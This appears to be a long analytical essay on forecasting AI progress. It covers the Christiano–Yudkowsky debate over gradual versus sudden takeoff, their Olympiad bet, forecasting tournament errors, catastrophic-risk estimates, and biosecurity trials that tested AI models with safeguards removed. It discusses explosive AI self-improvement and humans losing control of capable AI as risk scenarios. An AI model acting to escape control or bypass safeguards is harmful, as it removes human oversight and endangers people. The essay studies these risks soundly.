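OpenAI's list could serve as a baseline for future models. If success on it follows the S-curve, one more unit of ability would raise the success rate from 9% to 22%, or from 372 problems to about 870. Journalists would probably describe that as a sudden leap in mathematical ability, though the increase in ability would be half the size of one step in the table at the start of this section.

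Forecasts registered beforehand are the fairest test of whether such milestones were surprising. Cotra, for example, gave a 20% chance that AI would produce research worthy of a top mathematics journal, and later came to think it had done so "in spirit". If it has, someone who had said 60% gave the result three times the probability she did, which is only modest evidence against her forecast.

Cotra had named a type of achievement, not a particular conjecture. That makes a large difference to the probability. Suppose a forecaster in January gave each of 100 famous problems a 2% chance of falling to AI during the year. If the problems were independent, the chance that AI would settle at least one would be

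1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%

The forecaster should then not be very surprised when AI settles a famous problem, even though it was unlikely to settle any particular one. Commentators make forecasters look worse than they were when they pick the most striking success afterwards and ask who predicted it. But the problems aren't independent, because a model good enough to settle one may settle several. At least one success is therefore less likely than if they were independent, and a cluster like the one in 2026 is more likely.

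### What developers know before the public

The models behind the unit distance result and the October manuscripts were unreleased, so outsiders could not have tested them in advance. A company's staff can watch a model improve during training and may see several versions that the public never sees.

Progress can look abrupt to the public when a company changes its release delay or goes a long time between releases. If a company always releases its models three months after finishing them, the public sees the same trend three months late. But if the company then cuts the delay to one month, the next release contains two extra months of progress. If it releases nothing for half a year, six small gains that staff saw one at a time may reach the public as a single large one.

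The delay between finishing a model and releasing it makes outsiders' forecasting errors larger when they have the growth rate wrong. Suppose that in June, staff and outsiders both think time horizons double every seven months, when they actually double every 3.6 months, and both predict the horizon of a model due out in December. With a three-month delay, the company will finish that model in September. Staff have seen a model finished in June, so they extrapolate three months, and their forecast is too low by a factor of 1.3. The newest model outsiders have seen was finished in March, so they extrapolate six months, and their forecast is too low by a factor of 1.8.

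Private data also adds a third part to the decomposition of a miss:

result − forecast = (result − private trend) + (private trend − public trend) + (public trend − forecast)

Suppose a model scores 40 on some scale. A reasonable extrapolation from the developer's internal data would have given 35, one from public data would have given 20, and an outside forecaster predicted 18. The outsider missed by 22 points. Of these, 2 are forecaster error, 15 come from internal information that the outsider could not have seen, and 5 would have been missed even by a member of staff who followed the internal trend.

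Anthropic's internal models give some idea of how much outsiders miss. dprkay compared two internal models in METR's graph with public models of the same date and found gaps of 1.6 to 1.7 points on Anthropic's capability index, equal to about three weeks of progress at the recent rate. dprkay assumes that these were different versions of the same underlying models, so we can learn little from the comparison about a new model that is still months from release.

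According to Mowshowitz, adding the newest internal models raised the estimated speed-up only from about 1.7 to 1.9, but it also weakened the case for a single jump at Mythos.

METR's assessment also surprised Tom Davidson, who studies whether AI could speed up its own development. In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), he writes that AI was already much better at AI research than he had realised, and was improving faster. Mowshowitz is less forgiving of such surprise, arguing that people inside the companies had been warning of fast progress for some time and that outsiders could have given those warnings more weight. But companies gain from looking successful, and outsiders had no good way to check what company staff said.

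Some uncertainty remained even with access to private data. Anthropic gave METR figures on training and on unreleased models, and forecasts of a future model's performance. METR reports that its own staff and Anthropic's researchers had seen the evidence that Anthropic kept out of the public version, but were still very unsure how to interpret it.

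## The dispute over gradual and sudden progress

People who accept the same data can still disagree about what it implies for more powerful AI. The best-documented argument is between Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Both expect AI to transform the world, and both think it could kill everyone. But Christiano expects weaker systems to change the economy first, while Yudkowsky thinks a system that powerful could arrive when the world still looks fairly normal.

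### Christiano's argument from competition

In 2018 Christiano argued that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that has nearly as large an effect. His main reason is competition. If a company could raise the money to train an AI able to take over the world, then six months earlier it would have been worth raising half as much to train a less powerful one that could transform the world. Whoever did so would earn enormous profits for those six months.

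Paul Christiano proposed that a takeoff counts as gradual, or "slow", if world output doubles over some four-year period (19% growth a year) before it first doubles within a single year (100% growth). According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, world output now doubles about every 25 years, or 2.8% growth a year, so even a slow takeoff would be extremely fast by today's standards.

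Christiano thinks history mostly supports his view, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. He takes the comparison between chimpanzees and humans more seriously. Human brains are only about three times as large as chimpanzee brains, yet only humans build spacecraft. He answers that evolution never selected for technology, whereas AI developers will try to make every system useful. Yudkowsky replied that this shows AI could develop differently, not that it will. He argued that a fairly small change in design during evolution brought many abilities at once, so such changes are possible.

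### Yudkowsky's argument from thresholds

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky argued that important technologies often seem decades away five years before they arrive, even to scientists working on them. The title refers to experiments in which a room filled with smoke. People who were alone usually reacted, but people in groups were less likely to because they worried about looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke, but it makes leaving socially acceptable. Yudkowsky expects no such signal for AI.

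Yudkowsky's point about the five years is hard to use in forecasting because it starts from technologies that did arrive. One early reader objected that people had been calling AI ten years away for longer than the reader had been alive. Suppose 100 technologies seem decades away and five of them arrive within five years. Those five fit Yudkowsky's description, but someone who predicted that each of the 100 would arrive that soon would be wrong 95% of the time. His examples therefore give little reason to expect an early arrival, though they are a good reason not to rule one out.

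Yudkowsky accepts that some measures of AI will improve smoothly, but he doubts that people can use them to predict what AI will be able to do. In 2021 he wrote that a steady trend in brain size over a million years would not have helped anyone predict when humans would land on the Moon, which is the kind of thing people want to know.

He also compares self-improving AI to a nuclear reactor. If each generation of neutrons is k times as large as the last, then after n generations the number has changed by a factor of

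kⁿ

After 10,000 generations, the number falls to about one 22,000th of its starting value if k = 0.999, and grows about 22,000-fold if k = 1.001. Engineers can raise k smoothly, but the reaction changes from dying out to growing exponentially when k passes 1.

Christiano answered that AI will begin by adding to the work of human researchers, and that it would speed up their research, with each doubling of speed arriving sooner than the last. He argued that if some AI could improve itself explosively in a day, an AI from years earlier could have done it in a month and would have got there first.

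### AlphaGo as a test case

Before DeepMind's AlphaGo, no program had come close to beating a professional at the board game Go. Forecasters on Metaculus gave about a 30% chance that a program would beat a top player in 2016. They raised their estimate to 90% after AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, a professional of middling strength. AlphaGo then beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. This victory was well within what the forecasters thought possible, though many people remember it as a shock.

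AlphaGo used one neural network to suggest moves and another to judge who was winning. It combined them with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations by playing many games forward partly at random. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used a single network that learned only by playing against itself. It reached superhuman strength in three days and became the strongest version yet.

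*AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (Yudkowsky, 2017) presents AlphaGo Zero as evidence against the views of the economist Robin Hanson, who had debated Yudkowsky about how fast AI would improve ("foom" is slang for explosive self-improvement). Hanson expected progress to depend on accumulated knowledge and on specialised components from many companies, which would stop one laboratory from getting far ahead. But AlphaGo Zero used none of the Go knowledge that humans had built up over centuries, and it played better without it. Within about two years, Go programs went from losing to professionals to being far stronger than any human, without any AI redesigning itself.

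Yudkowsky admits that he would not have predicted AlphaGo either and would have lost money betting against the speed of its progress. Hanson replied that single innovations can produce large gains but rarely do, and that one system with a simple design is weak evidence of how complicated a broadly capable AI must be. Go has fixed rules, and a program can generate its own practice games, so AI progress in Go is a poor guide to AI progress in most work.

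Christiano estimates that the jump in Go equalled a few years of earlier progress, and he explains it mainly by investment. Individual programmers had written the best earlier Go programs, and then a large laboratory took over. Suppose, for example, that a program gains 100 points on the Elo rating scale each time the effort behind it doubles, and that effort has been doubling every two years. The program then improves by 50 points a year. If a company suddenly puts in 16 times as much effort, that is four doublings, which add 400 points. This equals eight years of progress at the old rate, even though each doubling of effort still adds the same 100 points.

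A jump of this kind, like AlphaFold's, should be rarer in a crowded industry, where no newcomer can multiply total spending by 16. But Christiano gave no figures for effort and playing strength in Go, and he said he didn't know much detail about what had happened with deep learning in board games.

The writer Gwern Branwen raised a further problem for the investment explanation. Progress in pure tree-search programs had stalled before AlphaGo, and by 2021 they were still far weaker than human champions, so spending more on the old method might have achieved little. Extra hardware during play doesn't explain the result either, since AlphaGo Zero needed only four of Google's AI chips to play, though training it took far more. The most likely explanation is that DeepMind's resources mattered because they paid for a new method. A forecaster could have guessed that such an effort would produce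 a large gain, but could not have predicted when someone would try from the old trend in playing strength.

### GPT-3 and AlphaFold in the 2021 exchange

In September 2021 Yudkowsky wrote a long response to Christiano's 2018 argument. The two then debated it in an online chat and, later that year, in public comments.

Christiano said GPT-3 was much closer to what he had expected than to what Yudkowsky's view implied. Pessimists had predicted, on weak arguments, that the benefits of larger models would run out, but the trends continued. Yudkowsky thought the important fact was that many abilities had seemed to appear together between GPT-2 and GPT-3. Both descriptions are accurate, since GPT-3's loss stayed on trend while its score on three-digit addition rose sharply. But Christiano was willing to predict benchmark scores and how much people would pay for AI, as well as loss.

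Each man accused the other of claiming after the fact to have been right. Yudkowsky said it wasn't enough for Christiano to report that GPT-3 hadn't surprised him, and contrasted him with Dario Amodei, who had predicted this kind of progress. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky kept saying he had been proved right but would not say what he expected next. Both complaints were fair, because neither man had published a forecast of GPT-3 precise enough to score.

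Yudkowsky argued that only DeepMind knew how to combine many existing ideas into a system as complicated as AlphaFold 2. A weaker version did come first, as Christiano's argument requires. But the first AlphaFold had most of the technology without bringing most of the benefit, because it was not accurate enough to replace experiments and AlphaFold 2 sometimes was.

Christiano replied that he didn't know what AlphaFold 2 was good for and guessed that its economic value was small. His theory would be in doubt if a project produced something worth far more than it cost in a field where many others were already investing, but not many others were investing in protein prediction. This is a reasonable defence, but it makes the theory less useful to forecasters, who would have to know beforehand which fields have enough investors for it to apply.

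Much of the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Christiano is about whether many groups will be working on the approach that leads to decisive AI. Yudkowsky pointed to the Wright brothers' aeroplane and the first nuclear reactor, which cost little compared with the vast sums others were spending on transport and weapons. In his view, companies could likewise spend trillions on AI while only one team worked on the approach that mattered. Christiano thinks the techniques behind decisive AI will already be useful for other things, so many companies will be paying to improve them.

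### The Olympiad wager

Christiano offered to bet on almost any topic in AI, science or technology, but he and Yudkowsky struggled to find a disagreement because both tend to extrapolate current trends when predicting the next few years. They eventually settled on whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* set out the terms of a bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky on the International Mathematical Olympiad in February 2022. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold under its time limits in at least one year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years, usually the sixth, with exceptions for types of problem that are easier for computers.

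Christiano at first put the chance of gold by the end of 2025 below 4%. He raised it after checking past contests and finding that four correct solutions out of six earned gold more often than he had assumed. Metaculus forecasters at the time gave about 8% to a closely related challenge, and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave 2.3%.

In a comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* before the 2025 contest, Christiano explained how he would judge the result. The AI could write proofs in ordinary language or in a formal language that computers can check. It would have 4.5 hours on each of the two days, and only complete solutions would count. A company could not make a hundred full-length attempts and report the best.

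The stake was credibility, measured in bits, where one bit is a factor of two in probability. If the AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain

log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit

and if it did not, Christiano would gain

log₂(0.92 / 0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits

Someone who had trusted them equally would therefore trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano after a gold medal, or Christiano about 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky without one. Christiano initially proposed that people update this way, then moved the idea to a footnote because neither man had thought about the question very carefully.

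In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental reasoning model had reached gold-medal level at the International Math Olympiad. According to the company's account, quoted in Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, the model worked under the same rules as human contestants, in two sessions of 4.5 hours, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. It scored 35 out of 42 points. Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky had won their bet.

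The model solved five problems but not the sixth, a combinatorics problem that counted as the hardest under Christiano's rule. So his 4% forecast looked better than his 8% one, at least for that year.

### What the gold medal was evidence for

Yudkowsky's forecast was better than Christiano's, but he too had thought gold unlikely, giving it a probability of at least 16%. People could also make a good forecast without his theory. One commenter on the wager gave 30%, which would have scored 1.9 bits better than Christiano's forecast. Another took Yudkowsky's side but said their reasons probably differed from his.

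Christiano had explained in advance why the bet would barely test his general view. Automated theorem proving had almost no trend to extrapolate, and few companies had invested in it, so his claim that progress is smooth in crowded fields implied nothing definite about the Olympiad.

He did not treat the bet as irrelevant, though. He wrote that a gold might raise his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that progress depended more on engineering effort than on steadily larger models. Those figures imply that he considered a gold about 2.3 times as likely if takeoff would be sudden:

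(0.5 / 0.5) / (0.3 / 0.7) ≈ 2.3

By Christiano's own earlier standard, the gold-medal result was moderate evidence for sudden change, but the way it came about weakens that evidence. Google DeepMind had reached silver-medal level a year earlier, and several AI systems achieved perfect scores a year later, which is the order one would expect if weaker versions come first. OpenAI also credited general advances in reasoning rather than a method built only for mathematics. Still, people who reinterpret a test after it goes against them deserve some suspicion, and Christiano's original figure is a useful check on how far to discount the result.

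Christiano was wrong about the speed and likely method of AI progress in mathematics, but this does not mean he was wrong about whether progress comes in small steps. In his comment before the 2025 contest, he wrote that public progress over the previous four years had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. He had thought that if an AI won gold, it would probably be a more traditional theorem prover in a year with suitable problems, and that a language model was very unlikely to be able to solve hard, unusual combinatorics problems.

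### Predictions that would separate the two views

A better test would use questions on which the two theories themselves give different answers:

| Question | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| How will world output grow? | It will probably double in four years before it doubles in one | There will be no four-year doubling before AI ends the world |
| What will the technology behind the decisive AI have earned? | Huge sums, for many competing companies | Possibly very little, if the AI is an unusual prototype |
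| How will AI affect AI research? | It will speed research up by increasing amounts | It may make little difference until shortly before explosive self-improvement |

The first question is the clearest, but Yudkowsky could collect his winnings only when the world was about to end. Christiano suggested settling the bet earlier, for example if the economy grew by 50% in one year after growing by less than 10% the year before. The result would still come very late for anyone hoping to prepare.

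Revenue gives earlier evidence. In 2021 Christiano guessed that income from Codex, OpenAI's early programming model, would quickly reach some level below $10 million a year and then double annually. No directly comparable figure exists, but the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI grew about 4.8-fold in 2025, so annual doubling was probably too slow. But that revenue was built up over several years and split among competing companies. As with the Olympiad, Christiano seems to have underestimated the pace but been roughly right about the sequence. Yudkowsky had said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years or took a massive leap in two, so the revenue figures are at most weak evidence against his view.

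The third question has become testable in 2026. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI's help. If the estimate is right, AI is making a large difference to research before it can do the work alone, which resembles the stage Christiano described in 2021. This favours Christiano's view a little, but it doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who had already objected that a sudden change could still come soon after such a stage.

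Both men also give some weight to the other's view. In the 2021 discussions, Christiano gave about a 30% chance to a fast takeoff by his economic test, and a 10% to 20% chance to the more extreme kind that Yudkowsky imagines. Yudkowsky has said that simple systems improved with more computing power much faster than he expected when he debated Hanson. He now finds it more plausible that AI could reach or somewhat exceed human ability and stay there for a while before becoming superintelligent.

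## What missed forecasts say about extreme outcomes

Christiano and Yudkowsky scored their Olympiad bet in bits because one result can be evidence for one forecaster over another without proving either right. We can use the same arithmetic to measure how much we can learn from the AI questions in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where both superforecasters and experts underestimated AI progress.

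### How much four misses prove

The Forecasting Research Institute reported the probabilities that each group gave to the four AI outcomes. If the outcomes were independent, the chance of all four is the product:

superforecasters: 0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 0.00003

experts: 0.214 × 0.25 × 0.435 × 0.086 ≈ 0.002

The experts' figure is about 65 times as large. Someone who assumed that exactly one group had the right probabilities, and at first thought each group equally likely to be right, should now be 98% sure it was the experts.

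But the outcomes weren't independent. Three were scores on language model benchmarks, and a language model also won the Olympiad gold, so faster progress in language models could have caused all four. Suppose the outcomes were possible only if language models improved fast, and were independent of each other in that case. If f is the probability of fast improvement, each outcome has probability p/f when improvement is fast, and the chance of all four is

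f × (p₁/f) × (p₂/f) × (p₃/f) × (p₄/f) = p₁p₂p₃p₄ / f³

If superforecasters thought fast improvement was 25% likely and experts thought it was 50% likely, the chance of all four outcomes happening would be 0.2% for superforecasters and 1.6% for experts, and the ratio between them would fall from 65 to 8. If the outcomes were so closely linked that an Olympiad gold guaranteed the other three, the chance of all four would equal the chance of the gold, which was 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for experts. The ratio would then be less than 4.

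The tiny products also make both groups look worse than they were, because multiplying any four probabilities gives a small number. A fairer question is how often a well-calibrated forecaster would get a product this low. For four independent questions, if k is the product of the chances of results at least as high as the actual ones, the answer is

k × (1 + L + L²/2 + L³/6), where L = −ln k

This gives 13% for the experts and 0.8% for the superforecasters. The experts' misses could easily be bad luck. The superforecasters' misses are hard to explain as bad luck if the questions were independent, but if all four misses had the same cause, they count as little more than one. The superforecasters' average probability was 9.7%, and outcomes that a good forecaster considers about 10% likely should happen about one time in ten.

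### Shifting a forecast or widening it

If results usually came out higher than forecasters expected, their forecasts were biased, and they should shift the whole distribution upwards in their next forecasts. If results came out both far above and far below their forecasts, they were overconfident and should widen the distribution without moving its median.

Suppose a forecaster predicts a quantity with a normal distribution (a bell curve) that has a median of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. A result of 80 or more would be extreme.

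| Correction | Median | Standard deviation | Chance of 80 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 10 | 0.13% |
| Shift up by 10 | 60 | 10 | 2.3% |
| Double the spread | 50 | 20 | 6.7% |
| Both | 60 | 20 | 16% |

Doubling the spread also raises the chance of a result of 20 or less to 6.7%, while shifting the forecast up lowers that chance.

For benchmark scores and revenue, the evidence mostly favours a shift. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of forecasts, including his own. In August 2025 he predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to be $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it reached $100 billion by July.

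Todd blames two mistakes for many of his low forecasts. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often predicted a result halfway between the faster and slower trends. He also thought of gains in percentage points when he should have thought in multiples. He corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his later forecasts were more accurate, though he was scoring himself on only a few questions. This suggests that his low forecasts came partly from correctable bias rather than unavoidable uncertainty.

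The right adjustment to a forecast depends on who made it and what it was about. Todd finds that leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and that what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI would not have large effects on GDP or employment by now. Raising every AI forecast because benchmark forecasts had been too low would have made these forecasts less accurate.

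The AI Digest survey also gives little reason to widen benchmark forecasts, since its 80% intervals contained about 81% of the results. There is more reason to widen forecasts about famous mathematical problems. In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems each with a $1 million prize, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, followed in November. Shifting forecasts a year or two earlier would have fixed many of the benchmark forecasts but made almost no difference to this one, which was 28 years too late. A wider distribution would at least have put more probability on early dates.

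Neither correction can settle how likely a jump is if it would be larger than any on record. Suppose one AI advance in 20 jumps more than five years ahead of its trend, and someone wants to know the chance of a 50-year jump. The answer depends on how quickly jumps become rarer as they get larger:

| Assumption about large jumps | More than 10 years | More than 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each extra 5 years makes a jump 20 times rarer | 1 in 400 | 1 in 10 trillion |
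| Jumps ten times as large are 100 times rarer | 1 in 80 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Jumps ten times as large are 10 times rarer | 1 in 40 | 1 in 200 |

A researcher with data on 30 advances would probably see no jump of more than ten years under the first two assumptions, and would have nearly an even chance of seeing none under the third. The data therefore couldn't show which assumption was right, although their estimates of the chance of a 50-year jump differ by a factor of 50 billion. All three could be wrong if a new mechanism caused the jump.

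### What years without a catastrophe rule out

For catastrophic harm, the record is simply that AI has never caused a disaster that killed a large share of humanity. If the chance of one is p each year and the years are independent, the chance of n years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that would still leave at least a 5% chance of such a record is about

p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it gives a 95% upper bound on the yearly risk.

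For the 14 years from 2012 to 2025, the bound is about 21% a year, or 19% without the approximation. At 19% a year, the chance of a catastrophe within the next five years would be about 66%. Fourteen years without a catastrophe can't on their own rule out a risk that high, though the actual risk may be lower. Lowering the bound to 0.1% a year would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe.

Even this weak bound depends on assumptions that don't fit AI well. The rule treats the risk as constant, but the AI systems of 2012, which could label photographs, could not have helped anyone plan an attack. If only the three full years after ChatGPT's release are relevant, the exact bound rises to 63% a year. The rule also treats the years as independent, but companies keep using similar models and safeguards from one year to the next.

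The rule also assumes that people could observe the event. That is reasonable for a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, but no one would be left to record human extinction. Anyone looking back will always find that it hasn't happened, however high the risk was.

### From new capabilities to harm

A person can cause a catastrophe with AI only if a system is capable of helping, the person uses it for that purpose, and safeguards fail. Most scored forecasts cover only the capability. Biology is where researchers have gone furthest in testing the other two conditions.

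The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. The median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants expected that to happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already matched a group of top virologists by April 2025. By the median expert's estimates, the early arrival of this capability made such an epidemic five times as likely.

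Forecasters made the opposite mistake about how much AI would help with practical lab work. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters and experts to predict the results of a trial by the nonprofit Active Site. The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a virus commonly used in research. Half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use AI models from mid-2025, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed.

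| Group | Complete all three tasks with internet only | With internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster's prediction | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist's prediction | 30% | 40% |
| Median prediction, all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The trial found no significant difference between the groups. If they were about equal in size, only five people succeeded without AI and four with it, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. But a true success rate of 27% with AI would almost never produce so few successes.

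Together, the two studies suggest that forecasters underestimated AI's knowledge of laboratory work and overestimated how much it would help a beginner do that work. A forecaster who knew only about the underestimate might have raised their estimate of the risk too far. When Parry and colleagues told participants the trial's results, their median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Newer models may help beginners more, and participants said they would raise their estimate to 0.7% if a future trial found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without it.

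Safeguards may matter as much as the capability. In the earlier survey, the median expert put the yearly risk of an epidemic at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also prevented users from bypassing safeguards and DNA suppliers had to screen customers and orders. By these estimates, these measures would remove about nine tenths of the added risk, though nobody has tested whether they would work that well.

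The AI Digest survey for 2025 tested forecasts of danger in another way, by asking whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigns to its own models. The levels are low, medium, high and critical. Epoch AI reports these median probabilities:

| Risk area | Increase in question | Median probability | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
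| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | OpenAI dropped the category |

On the three questions whose answers are known, these medians have a Brier score of 0.26. Someone who answered 50% every time would have scored 0.25, which is slightly better. Three questions are too few to show that the forecasters were poor, and outcomes with a 30% probability should happen fairly often.

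Epoch AI thinks forecasters failed to foresee how much AI could help people with only basic training create a biological or chemical threat, and that GPT-5.2 reached OpenAI's threshold for this. The Active Site trial used older models, so it doesn't refute that view. But a model can reach a higher risk level without causing harm. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. A cautious company may raise a risk level before anyone has shown that the danger is real, so the survey partly tested how well forecasters could predict OpenAI's caution.

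### Forecasts of major harm

Forecasters have also estimated the risk of catastrophe directly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel from May and June 2026. The Institute asked panelists how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The survey included a rapid scenario, in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030, and a slow one, in which it is still only a capable assistant by then.

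The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' estimates without an assumed scenario, along with the median from four leading AI models on a similar question:

| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, no scenario assumed | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
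| Four AI models, no scenario assumed | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

An expert who accepted all three medians for 2050 and then became certain that progress would be rapid should raise their estimate of catastrophic harm from 2% to 5%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of human extinction within the next few decades at 25%. To agree with him, an expert would need reasons beyond fast progress, such as a belief that people will lose control of very capable AI.

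The four AI models gave estimates from 1.5% to 7.5% for 2050. AI systems now match top human forecasters on ordinary questions, but *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) says researchers still need to learn how this skill declines on other kinds of question. The models' higher figures are therefore not a good reason to overrule the experts.

Forecasters consider smaller disasters much more likely. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Experts and superforecasters said that if such an event happens by 2050, there is an even chance it happens by 2035. This implies about a one in three chance of such an event by 2035.

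Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) describes another expert study with much higher estimates. Its participants gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes over five years. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for dangerous capabilities. But their definition of a catastrophe included $100 billion in financial losses or intangible harm on a "civilizational" scale, as well as more than a million deaths. Differing definitions could explain much of the gap between these estimates and the panel's.

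A single "P(doom)", or probability of doom, is even harder to interpret. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) suggests that people make up such numbers to avoid thinking through a complicated subject. The numbers are also very hard to check. Suppose one person gives a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030 and another gives 0.3%. If there is no catastrophe, the second person will have given that outcome a probability only about 1.1 times as high as the first person did (0.997/0.90). If there is one, the first person will have given it a probability about 33 times as high as the second did, but it will be too late for anyone to use the result.

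The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the tournament's 38 resolved questions and their views on any long-term risk, so good short-range records do little to settle disagreements about long-range risks. In the laboratory trial, the most accurate fifth of forecasters gave a 0.18% chance of a large outbreak, compared with 0.3% for the whole group, a small difference given how widely individual estimates varied.

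Forecasting skill may still help with long-range questions despite the lack of correlation, because luck probably explains much of the difference in scores on 38 questions. If only a sixth of the variation came from lasting skill, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as about 0.12, which is too small to detect reliably with 169 people. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the specialists in the tournament were more worried about AI than the superforecasters, and that four months of discussion barely changed either side's views. The specialists did better on how fast AI would improve, but the four AI misses don't prove that they are right about the danger, because none of those questions tested what would happen afterwards.

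Cybercrime forecasts can be checked sooner, because past losses already provide a trend to extrapolate. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that losses reported to the FBI rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. If they keep doubling every three years, they will reach about $84 billion in 2031. The median expert expected $46 billion if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. The panel may therefore be repeating the benchmark forecasters' mistake of predicting less than the trend implies. But a trend drawn from two years' figures is weak evidence, and these losses include crimes that don't involve AI.

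### Trend, black swan or dragon king

People can read the same surprises in at least three ways. The first, the trend reading, is that progress mostly follows measurable trends, and forecasters get it wrong because they ignore those trends or use an outdated rate. The second, the black swan reading, is that the events that matter most lie outside what people seriously consider. The third, the dragon king reading, is that a distinct mechanism, such as AI speeding up AI research, will produce changes much larger than the earlier record suggests, possibly after warning signs.

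| Observation | Trend | Black swan | Dragon king |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark forecasts are usually too low | Expected if forecasters rely on old, slow rates | Misses expected, but in no particular direction | Expected once feedback begins |
| Following recent trends removes most of the error | Expected | Not expected for the largest surprises | Expected until feedback becomes strong |
| AI's help speeds up AI research | Possible, as a change of rate | No clear prediction | Expected |
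| No AI catastrophe so far | Expected | Expected | Expected |

Forecast errors on benchmarks have mostly been in the same direction, and Todd's forecasts have improved. Both support the trend reading over the black swan reading, at least for ordinary benchmark progress. Todd also reports that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, so people who expected rapid progress could predict the general pace fairly well.

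The mathematics results look more like black swans, but only to some people. A solution to a Millennium Prize problem in 2026 would have astonished the researchers who expected one in 2054. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had predicted this kind of progress in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy", according to Todd. One correct prediction doesn't prove that Schmidt had a reliable method, since many people make bold predictions and the failures are easy to forget.

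A good explanation after the event doesn't show whether a surprise was a black swan or could have been predicted. Taleb includes such explanations in his definition of a black swan, but people also explain surprises that a simple trend would have predicted. AlphaFold 2 is easy to explain now that DeepMind has published its method, and it would be just as easy to explain if everyone had predicted it.

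METR's estimate that AI has sped up research at Anthropic best fits the dragon king reading, which depends on self-reinforcing progress. But the trend reading also allows the rate to change. To distinguish the two, researchers would have to see whether the speed-up keeps growing. Suppose time horizons double every 3.6 months on the trend reading, while on the dragon king reading the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes three quarters as long as the one before. After about eight months, the accelerating horizon would be only 1.6 times as long as the steady one, and METR's measurements of long horizons have had larger errors than that.

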